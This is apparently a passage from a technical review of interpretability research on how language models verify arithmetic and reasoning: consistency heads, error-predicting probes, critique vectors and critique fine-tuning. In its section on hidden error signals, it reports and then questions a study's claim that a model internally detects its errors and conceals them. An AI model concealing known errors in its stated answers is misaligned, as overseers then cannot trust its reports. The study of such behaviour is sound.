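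In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The correct solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model's next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", is its verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues built thousands of these problems from eight templates, always adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. To make flawed solutions, they replaced the correct sum with a wrong number between 10 and 19, such as 16 in this example, in the equation, the conclusion, or both.

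The table shows accuracy in percent. The solutions come in pairs, and a critic gets credit only if it rejects the flawed solution and accepts the error-free one. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "valid" would score 0%.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong conclusion only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
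| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right sum every time. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught almost every error when the two numbers disagreed and almost none when they agreed. It scored 99% on the ordinary pairs, so it can't have misjudged many error-free solutions, and its false acceptance rate on the repeated errors must be about 96%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 12.4% is harder to interpret because it also failed about 40% of the ordinary pairs.

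Repeated errors are common in real solutions. The pen solution that ends in $2, for example, computes 4 × 4 as 18 and then uses 18 for the rest of the calculation.

### Finding the circuit

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. The components include attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the hidden state at a single position.

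Activation patching could test every connection separately, but Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 85,000 of them at each position in the text. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead used *edge attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on an error-free solution that it calls valid, and record what each component outputs.
2. Do the same for the flawed twin, which the model calls invalid.
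3. Work backwards from the verdict in the error-free run to find how much a tiny change at each point would raise the score of "invalid" relative to "valid".
4. For each connection, multiply this sensitivity by the difference between the two recorded outputs.

If *z* is the output that a connection carries and *P* is the score of "invalid" minus that of "valid", then:

estimated effect = (*z* in the flawed run − *z* in the error-free run) · ∂*P*/∂*z*

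This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in *z*, so the estimate can be wrong when the change is large.

The researchers ranked the connections by estimated effect, kept the top 100, and added 20 at a time until the selected connections alone reproduced 99–101% of the full model's difference in scores. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They then kept only the connections that recurred across the templates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left 245 for detecting a wrong sum and 53 for detecting a wrong conclusion, with 49 in both sets. Those 49 alone reproduced about 80% of the score difference for either error, so the model seems to use much the same mechanism for both. Most of the connections for detecting a wrong conclusion are in the middle layers, at the position of the concluding number.

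### Consistency heads

At each position, an attention head gives every earlier position a weight that determines how much it reads from there. In layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head gives high weights to digits in the sum that match the corresponding digits in the conclusion. If the sum has 16 and the conclusion has 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both have 13 or both have 16, it links both pairs of digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these *consistency heads* and found several across the models, along with other heads that respond to mismatches.

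A head like this can't distinguish 13 and 13 from 16 and 16. If the verdict depends on such heads, the models should approve repeated errors, and the last column of the table shows that they usually do.

To test whether the heads cause the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a solution with 16 in both places. They then replaced the attention weights of six consistency heads with weights recorded on a solution with 16 in the first place and 13 in the second. Accuracy rose sharply. The procedure also worked in the other three models, using only two heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

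However, the researchers also multiplied the inserted weights by between 3.1 and 3.4. A head's weights normally add up to 1, so this signal was stronger than any the head could produce by itself. The control was also imperfect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, while the six random comparison heads are all in other layers. Other heads in layers 12 and 13 might have had a similar effect. The experiment shows that a strong signal of mismatched numbers can make the model reject a solution, even when both numbers are 16. But a rejection caused by this signal doesn't require the model to compute that 5 + 8 isn't 16.

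### Is the sum ready too late?

The models can compute 13 but don't use it to check the solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that this is because the check happens before the sum is available. They trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the hidden states at each layer, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. A head in layer 12 can read only what the layers below it have produced, at its own position or earlier ones. If the sum first appears well above layer 12, the consistency heads can't compare anything with it.

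They tested this by making the sum available in an earlier layer. They added the layer-22 state at the first digit of the written sum to the layer-1 state at the second digit. A model that has read "5 + 8 = 1" is about to predict the next digit, so its upper layers should contain the 3. Adding that state puts the 3 alongside the written 6, early enough for the middle layers to use it.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors then improved by "around 81%". This almost certainly means percentage points, which would bring accuracy to about 93%, because the paper describes the intervention as closing the gap and a relative improvement of 81% would bring accuracy only to 22%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3 also improved significantly, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly.

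The result supports the explanation, but 93% is suspiciously high for a model that scored only about 60% when the numbers visibly disagreed. The added state may have done more than supply the missing digit, such as making the model more likely to answer "invalid" in general. The paired scoring would reveal this if the researchers also added the state to the error-free twins, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. A more specific test would add the state from a different sum to an error-free solution. If the model compares the digits, it should reject the solution when the added digit conflicts with the written one and accept it when they match.

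Comparing the models gives mixed support for the idea that an earlier sum helps the check. The probes had some success in the middle layers of Phi-3, which was the best at catching repeated errors, but they also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was the worst.

A correct check is still possible with this order of layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so at later positions the last few could still use the sum from layer 22 to change the verdict. The explanation therefore also requires that the model never learned to do this. Even when solving, a model can give a wrong answer while the correct one can be read from its hidden states, as Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found for three-digit additions in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*.

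The task is also very simple. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum, so the models could have memorized all the answers. A longer calculation might use the layers differently. The preprint's abstract presents the separation between computing and checking as a likely reason "current LLMs" struggle to detect simple errors. In the version published in November 2025, Bertolazzi and colleagues limited this claim to "smaller-sized LLMs", which fits the evidence better.

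### Do circuits explain errors?

A circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers may not reproduce its mistakes. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* with several kinds of circuit, including some found with a refined version of edge attribution patching. In one task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park, and John gave a bone to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

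Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside each circuit with averages and compared the circuit's choices with the full model's. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but reproduced only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The circuit that reproduced the most errors was found by attribution patching and had 6,498 connections. The researchers then added attention heads that the original hand-built circuit had left out. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Much of what produced the errors had therefore been outside the original circuit.

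Zhang and colleagues' tests weaken part of *The Validation Gap*, because Bertolazzi and colleagues built their circuits only from pairs that the models judged correctly and evaluated them by the average difference in scores. In those tests, the hand-built circuit for the name task scored 96% on a similar measure but missed 85% of the model's errors. The circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B may therefore explain how the model catches mismatched numbers without explaining why it fails on 40% of ordinary pairs.

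The account of repeated errors depends less on the circuits, because the researchers also tested it by changing the full models' hidden states and attention weights. Those failures are also systematic, whereas GPT-2 small chose the wrong name less than 1% of the time. Circuits can also reproduce a model's errors. On a Python code task, one attribution circuit reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. For the addition task, one could run each circuit alone on the repeated errors and check whether it approves the same solutions as the full model.

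### Larger models and written working

The evidence from larger models comes from tasks other than checking sums. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. A model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. The paper focused on questions that models of 7 to 70 billion parameters got wrong even though they could answer correctly about each fact separately. Moving a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one, at the same position, produced the right answer for up to 66% of these questions.

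This fits the idea that a model can work out an intermediate result too late to use it. But a question counted toward the 66% if any tested combination of layers fixed it, so some of the successes may be luck. Also, in only four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later on average in failures than in successes.

In longer problems, the steps may follow the order of the layers less regularly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on questions that combine up to four facts. On four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer from the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first intermediate answer from the name that starts the question only at layer 5.6. This is hard to reconcile with a model that works out one fact after another in successive layers. They found no such reversal on two-fact questions,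 which are the closest parallel to adding two numbers and then comparing the result.

A model can get around the order of its layers by writing out its calculation. Once it writes "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is available to every later position from the first layer upward. A consistency head could then compare this 13 with the 16 in the candidate solution and detect the error it previously missed. This works only if the model does the sum itself, because a model influenced by the candidate solution might write 16 again.

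In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that does write down its working. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model writes out one attempt after another until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28, which it marks "this works". To check an attempt, the model only has to compare the result it has written with the target in the prompt.

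A few attention heads seem to be essential to this comparison. Lee and colleagues identified 33 heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model found a correct solution. They then disabled three of these, all in layer 17 of 36, and tested the model on 300 problems it had originally solved. It almost always failed to recognize its correct solutions and kept searching. The check again takes place in the middle layers, but here the model has already written the result, so the check can use it.

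This experiment tested only whether the model could confirm correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether the model could catch wrong ones. It also doesn't show whether the model would notice an error in its own arithmetic, since a wrong calculation that happened to end in 28 would still match the target.

Disabling heads had a weaker effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model trained for general reasoning. Even with 351 heads disabled, it usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself, in one case writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues suggest that its checking relies on a larger circuit. Its longer chain of thought also lets it recheck a result after a mistake, which a critic limited to one word can't do.

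## Error signals inside the model that it does not state

A model's hidden states can contain information about an error that its text doesn't mention. The probes on VAIR showed signs of this for shuffled solutions, which gpt-oss-20b usually accepted. Other researchers have found that hidden states while a model solves a problem help to predict whether its answer will be wrong. Some conclude that models know when their own reasoning is wrong, but this is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because much of the signal may come from how hard the problem is. Most of these experiments also use a model's own chains of thought, so they are only indirect evidence about critics that read someone else's solution.

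### A probe for wrong answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had nine models each write one chain of thought for each of 100 MATH problems. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a chain's final answer was wrong, using the hidden state at the chain's last word. They took the hidden state from whichever layer gave the best predictions on held-out chains.

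If *h* is the hidden state, the probe computes:

probability of a wrong answer = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the numbers in *w* and *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

A high AUROC on new problems shows that chains with wrong answers leave the model in a different state from chains with right ones, but not what the difference is. The probe can use anything that tends to accompany a wrong answer, such as a difficult topic or an unusually long calculation. The labels also don't mark where a chain goes wrong, so the probe doesn't have to learn to recognize the error itself.

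For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on 200 new problems was 0.95. The other four models that Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85. When they asked Qwen2.5-3B to rate its confidence, its ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong chains and 4.87 for its right ones. They conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them.

The model's stated confidence is somewhat informative, however. Nearly all the ratings were high, but wrong chains tended to get lower ones than correct chains, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Solving each problem five times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.82.

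Yuan and colleagues also recorded an oddly low accuracy for Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 33% of its problems, compared with 53% for the 3B version. A model 24 times larger from the same family should do much better, so some chains may have stopped before reaching an answer, or the marking program may have failed to find the answer. If so, the hidden state at the last word would differ because some chains end with an answer and others end mid-calculation. A probe could then get a very high AUROC without detecting any mathematical error. This is a guess, but checking how the chains end would confirm it or rule it out.

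### A signal that comes before the error

The probe could also predict the outcome from the first step of the chain, with an AUROC of 0.79. Yuan and colleagues report that the signal is present before any error appears in the text, and they regard it as early awareness of the error. But a model can't detect an error it hasn't made yet, so a signal this early is more likely to reflect the model's chance of failing.

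Other studies found that probes can predict this chance before a model writes anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, these probes predicted success on mathematics problems with an average AUROC of 0.84, while a classifier based on the words of the question scored 0.64. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did the same with trivia questions, and their probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. The models and problems differ from Yuan and colleagues', so the scores aren't directly comparable. But if a probe can do about as well before the first step, Yuan and colleagues' score of 0.79 after one step is little evidence of error detection.

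Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong chains for the same problem to separate the effect of errors from the effect of problem difficulty. They had each model solve 50 problems five times and kept the problems with both successful and failed attempts. The table shows the probe's average error scores on these problems. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

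| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Score, right chains | Score, wrong chains | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Wrong chains score higher, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figure. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and the four results range from about 0.54 to 0.69. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, correct chains scored higher than wrong ones (*d* = −0.30), though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance.

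*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Leaving difficulty out of the comparison roughly tripled the probe's apparent contribution, although the estimation method also changed. On a logic task, some signal remained even among answers to the same question. On another model, the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 57% of 102 pairs, but that was too few pairs to rule out chance.

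### Is the signal hidden from a reader?

Yuan and colleagues' claim of concealment depends on comparing the probe with a classifier that counted the words in the first step. The probe had an AUROC of 0.79, and the classifier had 0.59. They take the difference of 0.20 as a measure of the information inside the model that is missing from its text.

A word counter is a weak standard because it can't follow an argument. It would score "4 × 4 = 16" and "16 = 4 × 4" the same, and it can't detect when an equation misrepresents the problem. A competent reader might find signs of error that the word counter misses. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a language model trained to read the visible text predicted success about as well as the probe did.

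In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a stronger text classifier on two reasoning-trained Qwen3 models. Its eleven features included how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The classifier's AUROC was 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.78 for the 4-billion one, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. The probe's advantage was about 0.03 to 0.04, far less than the 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues found.

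### Earlier evidence of regret and self-verification

There is better evidence that a model can register a specific mistake after writing it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with error-free solutions. Each step of a solution defines one quantity, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the others it depends on. For example, a model might write "Define Central High's Film Studio as" when it hasn't yet computed the numbers needed to define that quantity.

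Right after the model named a quantity, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether the quantity was ready to compute. On the steps where the model had just made its first mistake, the probe recognized this about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe the model as "regretful". The evidence is more specific than a prediction about the final answer, because the probe's label concerns a definite fact about the step. (A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), predicted some of these errors before the model had started its solution, so both kinds of signal exist in the same models.)

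When the probe signalled an error, Ye and colleagues deleted the sentence and had the model try again, but this raised accuracy on one set of difficult problems only from 78% to 80%. Training a model from the start on solutions that contained mistakes followed by corrections raised accuracy to about 95%. They conclude that correction is a separate skill that a model doesn't acquire from error-free solutions.

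*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved from artificial problems to reasoning-trained models. These models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try another approach. The researchers split the chains of thought at these points, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the AUROC was 0.84. Probes trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on MATH, but scored only 0.56 on logic problems.

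The signal was partly present before the model wrote the intermediate answer. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe was at the end. The high share of right answers doesn't inflate the AUROC in this way.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer. The model wrote 24% less text, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without the probe, the model had kept working on problems it had already solved, so it wasn't making full use of the information the probe detected. But stopping early on easy problems would also reduce the text, and the comparison method couldn't do that because it stopped after the same number of attempts on every problem. So the experiment doesn't show how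 much of the benefit came from recognizing right answers and how much from recognizing easy problems.

### Four failed repairs

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded from four failed attempts that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments don't firmly establish this, and one is mainly evidence about what the probe measures.

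In that experiment, the model wrote twelve chains for each problem and the researchers selected the one with the lowest error score. For the 3B model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the twelve chains was correct on 88% of the problems. If the probe could rank chains for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95, it would usually have found a correct one. Its accuracy of only 62% suggests that the 0.95 comes mostly from telling hard problems from easy ones.

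Selection may work better when the labels are for individual steps. *ReProbe* (2025) describes a probe that scores each step as the model writes it, so a program can choose among several possible next steps. The probe's labels came from a larger model or from the model itself, and the paper presents the scores as reliable enough for making that choice.

Another experiment steered the model away from errors. If *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, Yuan and colleagues changed each hidden state as follows:

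*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

With α = 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that points in the error direction. With α = 8, it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. Removing the signs of a wrong answer evidently doesn't give a model the mathematics it needs to answer correctly. The 3B model's accuracy never rose by more than 3 points and fell by 6 at α = 8, while the 7B model gained 4 points at the same setting.

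Asking the models to revise answers that the probe flagged didn't help either. Even a perfect probe would have helped little, because accuracy rose by only one point when the researchers requested revisions of all the wrong answers and no others.

Finally, they transplanted hidden states from correct chains into new attempts at the same problems. Mixing the two sets of states in equal parts destroyed the 3B model's output, and none of its answers were right. This may have happened only because a state from one point in one chain does not fit another chain. The samples also seem small, since the reported percentages fit totals of 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy on these problems from 33% to 47%, which would be only two more correct answers.

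Transplanting a hidden state can sometimes lead a model to the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, moved single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer without reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the states produced the right answer, including some from chains that had ended in a wrong one. For each question, they also built a direction that favoured the successful states over the others. Turning the model's state toward this direction raised accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. This isn't a practical way to correct a model's answers, because identifying the successful states requires knowing the right answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the improvement disappeared.

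Internal checks can also affect what a model does. When Lee and colleagues disabled three attention heads, their model stopped recognizing its correct Countdown solutions. So although one probe's direction worked poorly for repair in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, that doesn't mean error signals in general have no effect.

### Planted errors that disappear in the answer

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used this sum to calculate that 10 eggs were left and that Janet makes $20. But in its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave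 the correct amount, $18.

Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains corrected the error without acknowledging it in between 55% and 78% of GSM8K problems, and corrected it within the chain in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the chain in 43% of the problems and without acknowledging it in 20%.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability, although the correction is visible in the final answer, which gives the sum again, this time with the right result. The model doesn't mention the discrepancy, so it may have detected the error or just recalculated while writing up the solution. The small models in *The Validation Gap* could likewise do a sum correctly without noticing that a solution had it wrong.

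Phan and colleagues hid the question to test whether the models ignored the chain and solved the problem afresh. The three models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. In those cases they could not have gone back to the question, but they could have redone the calculation from the chain, which contains the 3, the 4, the 16 eggs and the price. They probably weren't recalling the published answers, because they recovered just as often on new versions of the problems with different numbers.

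The same models seldom recovered from their own errors. On ordinary runs, a right answer followed a wrong chain in under 2% of problems, but this figure exaggerates the contrast because most of the chains were right and left nothing to recover from. Of the wrong chains, about 7% to 11% led to a right answer. The remaining difference is large, but we would expect one. The planted errors are slips like 3 + 4 = 6, which recalculating can fix, in problems that the models can nearly always solve. The models' own wrong chains are mostly on problems that they find hard, where the error can be a misunderstanding that recalculating does not fix.

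### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to recovery. They took 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and compared two runs on each. In one, the model gave the right answer after a chain with a planted error. In the other, it gave the right answer after a sound chain. They averaged the hidden states over the words of the final answer and subtracted:

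*critique vector* = mean state after a planted error − mean state after a sound chain

Both runs end in the right answer, so the vector can't simply encode whether the answer is right. Phan and colleagues also converted the vector into the words it makes more likely, which included "Wait", "but", "Nope" and "wrongly".

The vector may still partly encode the planted text rather than the recovery from it. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of run and applied it to runs where the model had failed to recover. A probe that detected only recovery would rarely have classified these runs as recovered, but this one did so 64% to 68% of the time. They point out that it classified nearly all real recoveries correctly, so it seems to respond to both the planted text and the recovery.

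The researchers tested the vector by adding it to the hidden states in one layer while models critiqued other models' solutions from ProcessBench. With the vector added, the share of flawed solutions in which the models correctly identified the faulty step rose by about 5 percentage points. Critique F1 rose by only about 2 points, from 80.3 to 82.6 for Qwen3-4B, and subtracting the vector lowered it. On BIG-Bench Mistake, adding the vector raised F1 by between 1 and 7 points. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the improvement doesn't come just from suggesting that something is wrong.

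A critic might also find more errors because it has become stricter, without becoming better at telling right steps from wrong ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* gives evidence of a direction for strictness in the hidden states of critics that read other models' solutions. The researchers had a critic judge each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the step containing the error. They compared the critic's hidden states when it accepted a solution with those when it rejected it, at the paragraph break just before it discussed that step. Because both groups contained the same solutions, difficulty can't explain the difference.

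Adding this difference at every paragraph break made critics find more errors but accept fewer error-free solutions. This suggests that the critic's tendency to accept or reject is partly set before it writes the check. In one case, an unsteered critic accepted (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 = *x* + 44, while the steered critic calculated the left side and got *x* + 59. Steering a critic toward strictness can therefore make it check the work as well as object more often.

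The researchers got better results by using a probe to estimate whether each solution was correct, then steering the critic to be stricter or more lenient accordingly. On ProcessBench, this beat majority voting by 3.7 F1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, with a quarter of the computation. The critic's hidden states evidently contained information about other models' solutions that its unsteered verdicts didn't reflect, although the probe had also learned from labelled solutions, which majority voting didn't use.

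Phan and colleagues' vector raised F1, but it may have done so only by changing how strict the critic is, since a critic that is too lenient will gain F1 just by objecting more often. A better test would compare steered and unsteered critics at the same rate of false objections.

### Why one direction helps and another doesn't

In one paper, an error signal can't repair anything, while in the other, a related signal improves both detection and recovery. These results may not conflict, because the researchers derived their vectors from different comparisons and tested them on different tasks.

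| | Yuan and colleagues | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Wrong answers and right answers, mostly to different problems | Right answers after planted errors and after sound chains, same problems |
| Vector | Weights of a probe | Difference between two averages |
| Position | Last word of the chain | All words of the final answer |
| Models steered | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, without reasoning training | Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8B to 32B |
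| Intervention | Subtract the vector | Add the vector |
| Main tasks | Solving new problems | Recovering from planted errors, finding errors in others' solutions |

Yuan and colleagues' vector probably encodes the chance of failure, which depends partly on the problem's difficulty. Removing the vector doesn't make the problem easier. The critique vector seems to encode something closer to disagreement with the text so far, and adding it makes the model more likely to write "wait" and recalculate. This helps when the model can do the calculation, as it can with planted arithmetic errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with these errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%.

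The way Yuan and colleagues built their steering vectors may matter too. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that a probe's weights generally don't point along the difference between the groups it separates, because the weights also cancel out noise. The steering vectors may therefore point in a direction that predicts errors well but that the model hardly uses.

Adding the critique vector made much less difference on ordinary problems. It changed accuracy on MATH by at most 1.4 points, and the gains on two sets of competition problems ranged from zero to about two problems out of 30. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on GSM8K from a starting accuracy of 58%, but its accuracy on that set is 96% elsewhere in the same paper. The gain is hard to trust without an explanation for this difference. Steering also did not reliably improve the six code-writing models in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), even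 though probes could predict whether their code was correct.

A direct comparison would apply both vectors to the same model, once while it solves problems and once while it critiques other models' solutions. If Yuan and colleagues' direction improved critique but not solving, their claim that the signal can't be used to improve the model's output would hold only for repair.

### Probes for locating the failure

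A critic needs to know where a solution goes wrong, but probes have so far been poor at finding this, even in a model's own chains. Subhnil and colleagues stopped incorrect chains at many points and had the model continue from each point several times. In some chains, continuations from early points could still reach the right answer, but after a certain step almost none did. They treated this as the step where the chain fails, though it isn't always the first invalid step, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it.

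They compared their probes with a rule that predicts the failing step from the chain's length alone, always choosing the step at the same fraction of that length. The failing step usually comes late, about 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model. On 2,289 new chains from that model, a probe trained to predict the failing step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the one type of probe they tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

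A probe trained on final answers also did badly on the chains with a clear point of failure. In the larger model, it rated 81% of these chains as probably correct, compared with 47% of the wrong chains that the model could still have recovered from at every point tested. We might expect the opposite from a probe that detected mistakes. Another probe, trained on how often continuations succeeded, reversed the order using the same hidden states. How researchers train a probe therefore heavily affects what it seems to find.

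The hidden states may still contain the location of the failure. Subhnil and colleagues based their labels on 4 to 16 continuations per point, so many of the labelled steps could be slightly off. They also recorded some hidden states too early, and for about half of the chains, the state they used for the last step came from an earlier step.

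## What transfers between training on critique and training on solving

If solving and critiquing rest on the same abilities, training a model to do one should make it better at the other. Researchers have tested this in both directions, by training models only to solve problems and measuring how well they critique, and by training models only to critique and measuring how well they solve. Training could also help in just one direction. For example, a critic that checks solutions by solving the problem again gets practice at solving, but a solver may never get practice at judging someone else's steps.

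Transfer doesn't prove that critiquing and solving rely on the same ability, though. A weaker model can learn mathematics from a strong model's critiques, and a good critic can improve a separate solver just by grading its work. Interpreting each result therefore requires knowing which model wrote the critiques and which one improved.

### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models to write critiques and then tested them on solving problems. Each training example paired a problem *x* and a candidate solution *y* with a critique *c* written by GPT-4o. Training maximized log P(*c* | *x*, *y*), the log-probability of the critique given the problem and solution. The 50,000 examples came from educational websites, and about two-thirds were mathematical. GPT-4o judged roughly 56% of the candidate solutions correct.

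For comparison, they trained the same models to write solutions, using three other sets of 50,000. The table shows solving accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original solutions, many of them wrong | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
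| GPT-4o's own solutions | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques gave the best result for all three models. Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so the advantage might have come from having more text to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with critiques of about the same length as ordinary solutions. The model scored 55.2%, still above the 50.4% it reached when trained on GPT-4o's solutions.

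The fourth row of the table is the best evidence that critiquing itself helped, and that the models weren't just learning from a stronger teacher's reasoning. GPT-4o wrote both the solutions in that row and the critiques. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the solutions did not help, while training it on the critiques added 11 points.

The evidence from a weaker teacher is less clear. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.0% when trained on critiques by GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 40.4% from training on verified solutions, but it is only 1.6 points higher than the result from training on GPT-4o's solutions. That margin comes from two of the six benchmarks, one of which has 30 questions, and the model did worse on two others.

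The comparison with GPT-4o's solutions isn't perfect either. Nobody removed the wrong ones, and GPT-4o wrote them without seeing another attempt that might have drawn its attention to a difficult step. A tighter control would have GPT-4o read the same candidate solutions and then write a clean solution to each problem. If training on those solutions worked as well as training on critiques, the benefit would come from what GPT-4o noticed in the candidates, and the model being trained would not need to learn to critique.

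Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and found faults in about 20%. In one example, the task is to solve 43*x*²/5 + 5*x* + 28/5 = 0. The candidate solution ends at (−5 ± *i*√4191)/86, and GPT-4o approved it after some invented arithmetic with square roots. The paper's own correction, (−25 ± 5*i*√213)/86, is also wrong. Multiplying the equation by 5 gives 43*x*² + 25*x* + 28 = 0, so the roots are (−25 ± *i*√4191)/86. The paper also places the error in the last simplification, although the solution had already miscalculated 4*ac* several lines earlier.

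### Did the trained models become better critics?

Wang and colleagues did not test this directly, but they let Qwen2.5-Math-7B critique its own solutions after the training and try again when it found an error. At the same sampling settings, self-critique lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 2.5 points. On a problem asking how many ways one of four bowls can be paired with one of four glasses, the model approved an answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected the correct answer of 16 in another.

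This is only weak evidence that the training failed to produce good critics, since the model may have found errors and then written worse solutions. Training on critiques improved solving, but we don't know whether it improved critiquing.

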